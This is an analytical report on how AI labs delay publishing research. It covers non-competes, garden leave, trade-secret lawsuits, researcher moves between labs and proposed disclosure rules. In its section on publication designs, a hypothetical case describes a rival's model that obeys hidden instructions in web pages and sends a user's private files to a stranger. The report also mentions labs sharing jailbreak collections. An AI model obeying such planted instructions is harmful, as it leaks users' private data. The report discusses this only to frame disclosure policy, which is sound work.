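Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, is the most famous researcher to have clashed with his employer over publishing. In November 2025, a few weeks after the dispute over FAIR's extra review became public, he announced that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company. The company, AMI Labs, works on "world models", systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves, and has said it will publish its research.

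LeCun had reasons to leave that were unrelated to Meta's changes to its publication rules. He had long argued that large language models could not lead to human-level intelligence, while Meta was spending heavily on them. Meta had also given new leaders control of its AI work and cut jobs at FAIR that October. The Decoder also mentions that LeCun opposed Donald Trump, while Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was more willing to work with Trump's administration.

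LeCun's case suggests that a publication rule can add to a conflict over a lab's purpose. It is weaker evidence that such a rule drives out researchers who otherwise like their work. He could also raise a great deal of money for his own company, which most researchers at FAIR could not do.

### The wait at DeepMind in London

A non-compete clause bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time. Garden leave also stops a departing employee from working for a rival, but the employer keeps paying them while giving them no work.

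In April 2025 Business Insider reported that DeepMind was using non-competes for some of its staff in Britain. They often lasted six months for people working on Gemini and up to 12 months for senior researchers, some of whom received full pay during that time. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who had moved to Microsoft, wrote on X that DeepMind staff contacted him every week in despair about their notice periods and non-competes. Google said that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

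Google does have an interest to protect. A researcher who finishes a strategic paper and joins OpenAI the following week could tell new colleagues what is in it six months before DeepMind publishes it. If the researcher had to wait six months before starting the new job, the paper would already be public.

A 12-month wait is harder to justify on those grounds. If DeepMind releases strategic papers after six months, every paper a researcher finished before leaving could be public halfway through the wait. The remaining months protect only what the lab never planned to publish, and they keep a skilled person away from a competitor. They also set the researcher back, because the length of task that the best models can handle grows about tenfold in a year at METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months.

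Zeki's numbers for DeepMind's British staff may also lag behind their decisions to leave. Someone on a long garden leave may not list a new employer or update an online profile until the leave is over.

### Shares and confidentiality agreements

Labs also hold on to staff by paying them partly in shares that they earn over several years, a process called vesting. If a researcher receives $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years and leaves after 18 months, they keep $1.5 million and lose $2.5 million. A rival can cover the loss with its own grant, so unvested shares make a move more expensive but don't delay it. A rich competitor such as Meta can afford such a grant more easily than a start-up or a university.

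Employees normally keep their vested shares when they leave. But in May 2024, Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit documents, departing employees could lose theirs if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it dropped the provision.

A confidentiality agreement usually applies long after an employee leaves, but it doesn't stop anyone from changing jobs. The employer also can't easily tell whether former staff comply, because a researcher who knows that an experiment failed can avoid repeating it without telling anyone why. A non-compete is easier to police, since the employer only has to find out where the person works.

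### Suing over trade secrets

A company that believes a rival has obtained its trade secrets can sue. The law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, and publishing a method ends that protection. An embargo therefore also preserves a lab's right to sue until the paper appears.

In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that former xAI employees had taken secrets, including source code for the Grok chatbot, to new jobs at OpenAI. The case centred on Xuechen Li, an engineer who gave a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. She dismissed it again on 15 June, this time without letting xAI amend its complaint. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that his presentation revealed any, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal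 of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

Her reasoning gives labs considerable freedom to recruit from each other. Asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Passively receiving information is not illegal either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. In July xAI appealed, and OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs. Neither the appeal nor the fee request appears to have been decided by early December.

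An engineer who changes companies faces much greater danger than the company that recruits him. The FBI has been investigating Li. His answers in a civil case could help prosecutors, but a court could hold his silence against him, as Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v. OpenAI lawsuit* explains. In January a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of espionage and stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August 2026 and called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports, but Ding still has a conviction for stealing trade secrets.

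Apple's July 2026 suit against OpenAI may test how far a company can go in recruiting. Apple accuses OpenAI of stealing hardware designs and alleges that a senior OpenAI executive told Apple staff to bring prototypes to their interviews. It says that more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI. OpenAI denies any interest in other companies' secrets. In October a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over more details of its recruitment practices (AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information*, 2026). OpenAI in turn alleges that a former employee took files on an unreleased AI product to Apple (Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*).

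These cases concern files, prototypes and specific disclosures. A researcher who leaves with only general skill and experience faces much less legal risk. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act forbids judges to block a hire merely because of what the person knows.

### Three sets of rules

A researcher's freedom to move varies more between places than between labs.

| | California | Rest of the United States | United Kingdom |
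|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compete clauses | Void, wherever the employee signed | Depends on the state | Enforceable if reasonable |
| Garden leave | Hard to enforce | Depends on the state | Common for senior staff |
| Trade-secret suits | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Recent reform | Stronger penalties since 2024 | Federal ban abandoned | New law promised in October 2026 |

California has refused to enforce non-competes since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. OpenAI, Anthropic and much of Google's AI staff are based there. An engineer at DeepMind's California offices can therefore join Anthropic immediately, while a colleague in London who worked on the same model may have to wait out a non-compete.

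Other American states differ widely. Minnesota bans most new non-competes, while a 2025 Florida law lets employers restrict some highly paid staff for up to four years.

#### The federal ban that never took effect

Non-competes have never been banned throughout the United States, although many articles from 2025 say they are. The Federal Trade Commission approved a national ban in 2024. That August, before it could take effect, a federal judge in Texas blocked it because the commission had probably exceeded its powers (Michigan Public's *Under Trump, the Federal Trade Commission is abandoning its ban on noncompetes* (2025)).

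The FTC dropped its appeals in September 2025 and said it would challenge unfair non-competes one at a time, according to Morgan Lewis' *FTC Rule Abandoned* (2025). It formally removed the non-compete ban from the federal rulebook on 12 February 2026, in *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026). State law therefore still decides whether a lab outside California can hold a researcher to a non-compete.

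#### Britain's promised reform

British judges will enforce a non-compete only if it protects a legitimate interest, such as confidential information, and goes no further than necessary. A researcher who thinks 12 months is too long can challenge it in court, but that costs money and the new employer may not wait.

The previous British government announced a three-month limit on non-compete clauses in May 2023 but never enacted it, according to DLA Piper's *Working paper seeks views on options to reform non-competes in employment contracts*. In November 2025 its successor proposed options including a complete ban and a ban for people earning below a threshold, perhaps £125,140 a year (Global Workplace Insider's *Government consults on major reform of non-compete clauses* (2025)). A threshold at that level would probably do little for senior AI researchers, who tend to earn more. The competition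 regulator, the CMA, supported reform because it considers job mobility important for economic growth.

In September 2026, Inherent Labs, an AI start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter signed by 20 founders. The letter called for an end to non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave, according to the Ukrainian report *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи* (Сизов, 2026).

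On 9 October Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised legislation to stop non-competes being a "drag on innovation" (quoted in Crane (2026), *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*). The government has promised to restrict non-competes, which could mean less than a ban, and the AI minister said it would also look at long notice periods. Finance and consulting groups want reform instead of abolition (Ingham (2026), *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*). Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities* reports that the Budget later in October offered employers little clarity.

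A ban on non-competes alone might change little at DeepMind. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects British firms to make more use of garden leave. Researchers would still have to wait, but on salary. Google can afford to pay people not to work, while a small company trying to protect its secrets probably couldn't.

### What happens when states enforce non-competes

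Michigan had banned non-competes since 1905, but when legislators replaced the state's competition law in 1985, they apparently repealed the ban accidentally. The repeal provided an unusually good test of how non-competes affect mobility. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) used patents to track inventors' moves between employers, and compared Michigan with other states that still did not enforce non-competes.

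Michigan inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in those other states. The effect was about twice as large for inventors who worked in a narrow technical field or whose skills were especially useful to their current firm. Researchers who train frontier models have similarly specialised skills, so a non-compete may hold them back more than it would an average engineer. But several labs want those skills, and a lab may be willing to hire someone months before they can start. Patent data also omit people who moved without patenting anything afterwards.

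Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei (2023) studied how non-competes affect innovation, using changes in US state law from 1991 to 2014. When a state made non-competes easier to enforce by an average amount, its inventors produced 16 to 19% fewer patents over the next ten years, with each patent weighted by how often later patents cited it. People in innovative industries also changed jobs less and started fewer companies.

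Companies often argue that they need non-competes to make research worth paying for, much as a lab might defend an embargo. Johnson and colleagues found some support for this, because publicly traded companies invested more when non-competes were easier to enforce, but those companies also produced less innovation. Part of the drop in patents may reflect inventions that firms kept secret because staff could leave less easily, although Johnson and colleagues concluded that the loss of innovation was real. Their main estimate covers whole states, so DeepMind could still gain from making its researchers wait even if British AI research as a whole loses.

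## Does know-how spread when researchers change employers?

Researchers who change employers spread know-how, but much of it goes to companies that already lead in AI. A rival that hires someone from Google DeepMind can use that person's experience before DeepMind publishes anything, while universities and the public usually learn nothing from the move. Some researchers leave to start new labs, which spreads know-how to more companies, though larger firms sometimes hire those teams away.

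### What a researcher can lawfully take along

Researchers who change labs may bring their skill, but not code, documents or trade secrets, such as an unpublished training recipe, even if they know it by heart. Companies can't use the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive to stop people from using skills and experience they gained honestly in a previous job (Chapter I, *Subject matter and scope*). British and American courts also distinguish an employer's secrets from an employee's general skill.

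A researcher's skill can be worth more to a new employer than a paper. The most sought-after researchers bring judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running very large experiments and the ability to recruit other scientists, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

Researchers who change employers also know what didn't work. Suppose a lab has ten plausible ways to stop a training run from failing, and only one works. Testing them in random order takes 5.5 tests on average. If a new colleague can rule out six of the bad ones, the average falls to 2.5. Published papers would rarely help as much, since they mostly report successes.

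The law is less clear about knowledge of what failed. American law can protect the results of expensive failed research as a trade secret, so a researcher who changes labs shouldn't give the new one a list of the old one's failed experiments. But it would be very hard to prove that a researcher who argued against a bad idea was using a secret.

Former employers have an even harder time proving a case against the company that hires the researchers. When Judge Rita Lin first dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026, she wrote that xAI had merely pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)). xAI had not alleged facts showing that those employees used stolen secrets at OpenAI, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for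 Now* (2026). Sarah Tishler, a commercial litigator quoted by Beck Reed Riden, explained that even when an employee has downloaded files, the former employer has to show that the new one received and used the secrets.

### Evidence that companies learn by hiring

Economists and management researchers call the spread of know-how through hiring "learning by hiring". In 1999 Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut used patents to follow semiconductor engineers between companies. They found that in some regions, notably Silicon Valley, inventors drew heavily on earlier inventions from nearby firms, and that engineers' moves between those firms helped explain this pattern.

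Jaeyong Song, Almeida and Geraldine Wu (2003) studied engineers who had moved from American companies to foreign ones. The new employer was more likely to build on the old employer's inventions if the engineer's expertise differed from what it already had and if the engineer worked outside its main field. Companies that relied heavily on their own earlier inventions learned less.

By that reasoning, Anthropic may learn less from hiring another language-model specialist than from hiring a biologist. It may also learn less from that specialist than a new company would. But a frontier lab may be better at using what the specialist knows, because it has the chips to test it.

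Patents are public, so the new employers could have read about those inventions without hiring anyone. Yet they built on the inventions more after hiring an engineer, which suggests that people help a company use even published knowledge. Ending embargoes would therefore not remove the advantage of hiring. Patents are a limited guide to AI labs, though, because labs often keep training methods secret instead of patenting them.

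### Where AI workers went before ChatGPT

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces moves between companies from 2010 to 2022, using about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. It counts a job as AI work if the job's title or description contains one of 213 terms. It covers only publicly listed companies, and only moves within the United States, within Europe or within Southeast Asia.

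The study called a company central if its PageRank score was in the top tenth of its market. Companies score high when they hire from other high-scoring companies.

| | AI workers | Other workers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hires made by the top tenth of hiring firms, 2010 | 55.8% | About 83% |
| The same share, 2022 | 73.0% | About 83% |
| Central US firms still central a year later | 72.6% | 90.5% |
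| Central European firms still central a year later | 66.9% | 91.0% |
| Central Southeast Asian firms still central a year later | 32.0% | 79.8% |
| Other US firms that became central within a year | 3.6% | 1.1% |

AI hiring became more concentrated, though in 2022 it was still less concentrated than other hiring. The central firms also changed more often. A small group of firms can take a growing share of hires even as its members change. For example, one company might hire 56 of 100 AI workers this year, and a different company might hire 73 of 100 next year.

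Companies that had already hired many AI workers attracted more of them. Li and colleagues estimate that a US company with twice as many past AI hires as another could expect about 2.06 times as many new ones, compared with 1.95 times for other workers. The difference is small in any one year but can add up over time.

Both trends may be partly due to small numbers. When most companies hire only one or two AI workers a year, the leaders can't be very far ahead, so concentration tends to rise as hiring grows. A few moves can also push a company into or out of the central group.

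The central group is also much larger than the group of frontier labs. The American network had 2,255 companies in 2022, so about 225 of them were central. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple led the list, but the top ten also included Walmart and General Motors. The company in 220th place dropping out is weak evidence of whether a newcomer could displace Alphabet.

Li and colleagues found that a typical rise in a company's centrality score (one standard deviation) went with a 2.3% higher value the next year, after accounting for the size of its AI workforce. Companies whose scores rose sharply gained about 10% in value relative to similar companies whose scores didn't. The new hires may have brought useful knowledge, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that good prospects could attract both researchers and investors.

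Li and colleagues also ended their analysis in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out and the present race began, because their data on later job moves were less complete. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because neither was publicly listed. The study therefore shows that the leaders in AI hiring used to change fairly often, but it can't show whether today's leaders are as easy to displace.

### Do the companies that hire them produce more?

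In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) tested whether companies benefit from hiring AI workers away from firms that employ many of them. They studied 3,502 listed American companies from 2010 to 2023. Of these, 2,189 had hired AI workers, who came from nearly 16,000 other organisations.

For each company, they calculated the average share of AI workers at its recruits' previous employers. If a bank hires three people from a firm where 10% of staff work on AI and one from a firm where 2% do, its score is:

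¾ × 10% + ¼ × 2% = 8%

They then compared the sales of companies in the same industry, after accounting for their capital, materials and staff. Companies with twice the score had about 0.35% higher sales. When they also accounted for the hiring of other IT workers, the difference fell to about 0.14%, or $1.4 million a year for a company with $1 billion in sales.

Wang and colleagues describe the spillover from AI workers as two to three times that from IT workers, relative to the size of each group. AI workers made up about 0.2% of the workforce, compared with about 2% for IT workers in earlier research. In absolute terms, the earlier estimates for IT workers were larger.

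#### Which former employers matter

The gains came mainly from recruits whose previous employers had few layers of management for their size, or ran many experiments, such as testing two versions of a product on customers. When Wang and colleagues accounted for either trait, the share of AI workers at the previous employer no longer made a detectable difference. When they included both traits, only the number of management layers still mattered. Wang and colleagues think people at firms with few layers do more varied work and learn how to make AI useful in practice.

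However, their measure of a flat hierarchy is questionable. They divided a firm's number of employees by its number of levels, counting at most 12 levels. A company with 12,000 employees and 12 levels would score 1,000, while a start-up with 40 employees and four levels would score 10. The result may therefore partly show that firms benefit from hiring from large companies.

It is also hard to tell whether the recruits caused the higher sales, because well-run companies may both sell more and attract people from better employers. Wang and colleagues compared different companies within an industry, not the same company before and after it hired. They tried to address this using differences in how strictly American states enforce non-compete clauses, which affect hiring but should not otherwise affect the hiring company's sales. The estimated effect on sales remained positive.

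Most of these recruits were not training frontier models, and a listed company may hire a machine-learning engineer just to improve its sales forecasts. A recruit who knows how to train a frontier model could be worth far more to a rival lab, but sales at 3,502 ordinary companies can't show how much more.

### Leavers who start new labs

When researchers leave to found a company, their know-how spreads to at least one more firm. In 2023 a former DeepMind researcher and two former Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris. The company released an open-weight model within months, so outsiders benefited from the move too. Mistral has since become less open, judging by its falling transparency score.

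A more recent example is Discovery Loop, which builds AI for science, engineering and machine learning. Jeff Dean founded it in August 2026 with three other prominent Google researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. That December, Dean reported in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that the company had raised $1.2 billion and had 43 people, or about $28 million per person. It had also run more than 5,000 automated attempts to improve its own models and systems.

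Discovery Loop has begun sharing early results with "a small group of companies". Its website offers research updates by email, so it may publish more later. Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that aren't purely in its financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Those decisions could include publishing useful methods, but Dean has not promised that.

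Google has not entirely lost the know-how of the people who left either. Alphabet invests in Discovery Loop and supplies it with computing power. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Google would also work with the start-up on software for machine-learning systems.

Some researchers leave AI labs to found their own companies. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and it had raised $3 billion by January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence is also well funded, and some of Silver's former colleagues founded Reflection AI. Training large models takes so much computing power that founders need large investments, so this route is mainly open to researchers whom investors already know.

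New labs can be secretive too. Former research leaders from OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta helped found Recursive Superintelligence, which aims to build AI that improves itself. Google's venture-capital arm co-led its £480 million funding round. BusinessCloud called the company secretive and noted that no staff were linked to it on LinkedIn. But Kahn (2026) reported in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* that by June 2026 Recursive had published some early results, including an 18% improvement in processing speed across 235 tasks.

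### Moves between the largest labs

In June 2026, DeepMind lost two of its best-known researchers within days. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, left for OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Neither gave a public reason. Kahn, who had interviewed Jumper several times, doubted that money was the main reason. He thought Jumper probably saw a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic, which wanted to do more in biology.

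These moves spread know-how without adding a new competitor, because OpenAI and Anthropic already had large research teams and a lot of computing power. Many less famous researchers also moved to established labs. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% joined Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta.

Publishing an idea evidently doesn't give rivals everything its inventor can offer. OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, even though the transformer paper had been public for nine years. He will lead research on how OpenAI designs its models, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*.

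### Hiring a start-up's whole team

Shazeer had left Google once before. He helped build its early chatbot, LaMDA, became frustrated that Google was slow to turn it into a product, and left to co-found the chatbot company Character.AI. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him and some of his team back, less than two years before he left again. The deal also gave Google a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology, and the start-up remained a separate company.

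Google used a similar arrangement with the start-up Contextual AI in May 2026. It agreed to pay about $100 million to license the company's technology and hire more than 20 of its researchers, including its chief executive, Douwe Kiela. Bloomberg Law's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) attributes these figures to unnamed people. The following month, Axios reported that Nvidia had hired the team behind Essential AI, including Ashish Vaswani, another co-author of the transformer paper.

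After a deal like this, the start-up may still own its code and be free to license it to others, but it has lost many of the people who know how to improve it. Know-how that had spread to a small company moves to a large one, which in the case of Shazeer's team was the company it came from.

Such deals can also avoid some of the scrutiny that a takeover would attract, because the buyer doesn't acquire the company. But in 2024 Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, decided it could review Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI as a merger, although it then cleared the deal.

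However, the deals may also help competition, because investors may be more willing to fund a new lab if they expect a large company to pay for its team later. Without that prospect, some of these researchers might never have left their first employer.

### Can a rival hire its way past an embargo?

A short embargo gives rivals little time to hire someone who knows the method. Suppose each person who knows it has a 20% chance of leaving in a year, and 60% of leavers join a leading rival. Each then has a 12% chance of moving to a rival in a year. If n people know the method and make their decisions independently, the chance that at least one joins a rival within t years is:

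1 − 0.88^(n × t)

| People who know the method | Within six months | Within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27% | 85% |
| 20 | 72% | More than 99% |

The 20% departure rate is an assumption, and colleagues often leave together, which makes it more likely that nobody leaves in a given period. The table also counts only the person's arrival, not how much the rival gains from it. Someone who joins a rival five months into a six-month embargo can save it at most a month of waiting, and they cannot legally disclose the method. Garden leave may also keep them from starting until the paper is published.

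Researcher mobility is a much greater threat to secrecy when a lab never intends to publish a method than when it only delays publication. A lab can probably keep a method from its rivals for a few months by telling only five people, but it would struggle to do so for years. Telling so few people also prevents the rest of its staff from using or improving the method.

People outside the leading labs learn less when researchers change employers than when they publish. A university usually can't match a frontier lab's pay or computing power, and a rival that hires an expert has no reason to share what it learns. If the expert knows about an unpublished flaw in Gemini, the new employer may avoid the same flaw, but Gemini's users still won't know about it.

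Leaving an employer can make a researcher's later work more public, as Nicholas Carlini and Yann LeCun both hoped when they left theirs. But it doesn't release any papers the employer held back.

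## Which publication rules would keep the benefits of delay at less cost?

A lab could warn the affected company about a flaw at once and still keep most of its head start by withholding only the training method until a fixed date. Labs and governments have tried parts of this approach, but no frontier lab appears to have combined them. Any such rule would also require someone to decide what a paper is about, which is currently left to the lab.

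A hypothetical example makes the designs easier to compare. On 1 July, researchers at a lab finish a paper on a training method that teaches a model to ignore instructions hidden in web pages. The method also makes the model better at long tasks, which is commercially valuable. While testing it, the researchers discover that a rival's model, already on sale, obeys hidden instructions in a certain format, even when they tell it to send a user's private files to a stranger. The rival could block that format within weeks, but only the new method removes the cause. Under an ordinary six-month embargo, the lab tells nobody about the method or the flaw until 1 January.

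### Sorting papers by content

A lab could publish flaws and safety methods quickly while delaying capability methods, without needing anyone else's agreement. Anthropic's 2023 policy already divides research roughly this way, though it sets no end date for the delay.

The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* gives some idea of how the fast route works in practice. A senior Anthropic researcher told its author that staff were "generally very free to publish things" but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it up, so permission alone doesn't get everything published. The post suggests publishing early results as short research notes, which would take less effort.

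The lab would have to split the hypothetical paper. It would tell the rival about the flaw on 1 July, tell the public after the usual 90 days, and hold back the method until January. For three months, other developers would know about the flaw but not the best remedy. The method is also a safety method, so under its own rule the lab should publish it quickly.

A lab that wanted to keep the method to itself could point to the gains on long tasks and call it capability research. A reader's comment on *On closed-door AI safety research* makes the same point about scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. According to the comment, scalable oversight makes up much of the labs' safety research but also helps them build better models, so they probably don't want to publish it by default. If every paper that mixes safety and capability research takes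 the slow route, there may be very few papers left for the fast one. A stricter rule would put mixed papers on the fast route unless the lab can cut out the capability part.

### An embargo that ends by itself

Under this design, a paper comes out after six months unless a named manager renews the hold in writing and gives reasons. The author no longer has to argue for release. The lab can adopt the rule on its own and may give up little by doing so, since many methods lose their value quickly. The rule doesn't protect the rival's users, who stay exposed until January.

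A lab could game this rule by renewing every hold. If it renews the same share *p* of its six-month holds each time they run out, the average hold lasts 6 ÷ (1 − *p*) months, which is 12 months if it renews half of them and 60 months if it renews 90%. If the rule allows only one renewal, the average is 6 × (1 + *p*) months, or 11.4 months even at 90%. Limiting renewals therefore probably matters more than requiring reasons for them.

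Since 1951, a peacetime order to keep an American patent application secret has lasted at most a year unless a government agency renews it. More than 5,000 orders were in force at the end of the 2010s, so agencies evidently find renewal easy. Under the 18-month rule for publishing ordinary patent applications, officials cannot extend the delay.

A lab could also delay the start of the clock by calling a paper unfinished. Starting the clock when the authors first submit a draft for internal review would make that harder.

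### Announcing the result first

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a four-level scale of disclosure for safety research. It lets a lab withhold dangerous or commercially confidential material as long as the lab says it is doing so.

| Level | What the lab releases | The invented paper |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data, tests and results | Everything on 1 July |
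| L1: public with redactions | The same, without sensitive details | The results, without the attack format or the recipe |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders only | Selected researchers repeat the tests |
| L3: delayed release | A notice that the material exists and why the lab is holding it, then the material | A notice on 1 July and the paper on 1 January |

Navaie compares this to the drug industry, where companies publish trial plans and side effects but not how they make their drugs. Similarly, the lab could publish how well its method blocks hidden instructions without explaining how to train a model with it.

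A committee would approve each restriction. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an outside expert, though a company could sometimes use its own safety staff in place of the expert. The committee would record who could misuse the material, how much harm that might do, whether redaction would help, which level applies and when to review the decision. A public log would list the members' names. Anyone could contest a decision, and a second committee with at least half new members would then review it.

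The questions on that form are all about misuse, although the ladder also covers trade secrets. A lab that only wants a six-month lead cannot fill it in honestly and may be tempted to invent a misuse risk. A separate box for commercial reasons would fix this.

Nobody has tried the full procedure. Navaie describes the wider code of research standards that contains the ladder as a proposal that still needs testing. He scored eight existing papers against the code, mainly to see whether the scoring worked. But labs have made announcements that resemble L3, such as Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement on encryption, which gave no release date for the methods. A notice also has to be specific enough for outsiders to plan around it, and OpenAI's early announcement of its mathematical results was too vague for that.

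Rivals also learn from a specific notice that the idea works. If this halves the average time they need to find the method, from 12 months to six, the lead from a six-month embargo falls from 4.7 months to 3.8 by the earlier formula. Losing four weeks matters, but a lab could bear it. Alerting attackers is worse. If a notice said that the rival's model leaks files through hidden instructions, attackers would know where to look before the rival had fixed the flaw, so the lab would have to leave it out.

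### Private sharing

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, they signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about flaws that attackers could exploit, threats such as attempts to break into a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for instance to improve their defences or tests.

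If the rival is a member, the lab could warn it on 1 July, and the other members could check their own models. The lab could keep the training method secret, because the three categories cover dangers but not remedies. xAI, start-ups, Chinese labs and universities would not be warned.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that, nearly a year into their information-sharing agreement, members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks (requests that get round a model's safeguards) and better safety protocols. The Forum says this made members' models safer, but it has given no figures, and the full agreement isn't public. A member could share very little without outsiders noticing. It could also treat a private warning as a substitute for publishing, and users would then never learn of the flaw. Each private warning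 should therefore come with a date for publishing the flaw.

A lab could also tell a government body such as AISI, which could then warn companies outside the Forum. The Forum is exploring this, but argues that sharing shouldn't trigger legal reporting duties, because companies would share less if it did. That is probably true, but companies that dislike reporting would also make this argument.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published what they found. This is the closest real case to publishing a rival's weaknesses with the rival's consent. But they tested only models that were already public, and the International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that competition law may discourage joint work on unreleased models.

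#### Is sharing legal?

American antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals that limit what they sell. Sharing a warning about a flaw doesn't limit sales, so it should carry little legal risk, but an agreement to delay releasing a model until everyone has fixed the flaw is much riskier.

Companies' lawyers are still cautious. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony about distillation, a way of copying models, by Chris Meserole, the Forum's director. He said that members had been careful even about discussing how to detect it and had not discussed how to counter it. Regulators added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In early 2026 they asked for comments on the subject, due by 24 April (DLA Piper, 2026).

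Four members of Congress, two from each party, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 to protect companies that share information about certain AI security risks or jointly delay a model because of them. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and solely to address those risks, and would have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay. The bill covers dangers such as biological weapons, serious threats to infrastructure and loss of control over AI, so a flaw that leaks private files might not qualify. An article in Just Security supports the bill, and its writers advised the bill's sponsors.

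AI companies have also sought a broader antitrust exemption so that they can slow development together. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted their sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. A lawsuit reported in AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) alleges that four labs have already coordinated a slowdown. But the lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The dispute is mostly about slowing development, so it would be a poor excuse for not warning a rival about a flaw.

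### A reviewer outside the product line

People who sell a model have a stake in what its makers publish about it. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a former OpenAI policy researcher who said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Accounts of OpenAI differ, though. Leo Gao, who worked there, wrote that the company published most of its research relevant to catastrophic risk, while Steven Adler, who had left, recalled resistance on several projects.

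A reviewer who doesn't answer to product managers could decide which route a paper takes. The reviewer might be a safety officer who reports to the board, or someone from another organisation whom the lab trusts with its secrets. For the invented paper, the reviewer could order the lab to warn the rival immediately, set the 90-day deadline and let the lab keep the method secret until January.

Labs have let outsiders review their models but, as far as anyone has reported, not their decisions to withhold papers. Their negotiations with evaluators suggest they would resist giving a reviewer the final say. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a compromise for evaluations, in which the developer can block the release of findings but the public still learns the purpose and dates of the work. Under a similar rule, a lab could overrule its reviewer but would have to announce each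 time it did so.

The lab could still choose a friendly reviewer or send a harmless summary instead of the paper. Navaie suggests random checks on published research, and a reviewer could likewise pick unpublished drafts at random to read in full.

### A yearly count

A lab could publish a yearly count of the papers its staff submitted for review and how many it released, delayed or blocked. No frontier lab appears to do this. The patent office already reports each year how many inventions are under secrecy orders without revealing what they are, which shows that this kind of reporting is possible.

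The count would be most useful if the lab also said how many papers in each group reported a serious weakness. Outsiders could then correct for the publication bias described earlier.

Publishing a count of delayed and refused papers does not help the rival's users in July. A lab can also lower its count by discouraging researchers from submitting papers it would refuse, and researchers who expect a refusal may not write the paper at all. A small lab might reveal something to competitors by reporting that it had delayed two papers, but they would learn almost nothing from the totals of a lab as large as DeepMind.

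### Who would know what, and when

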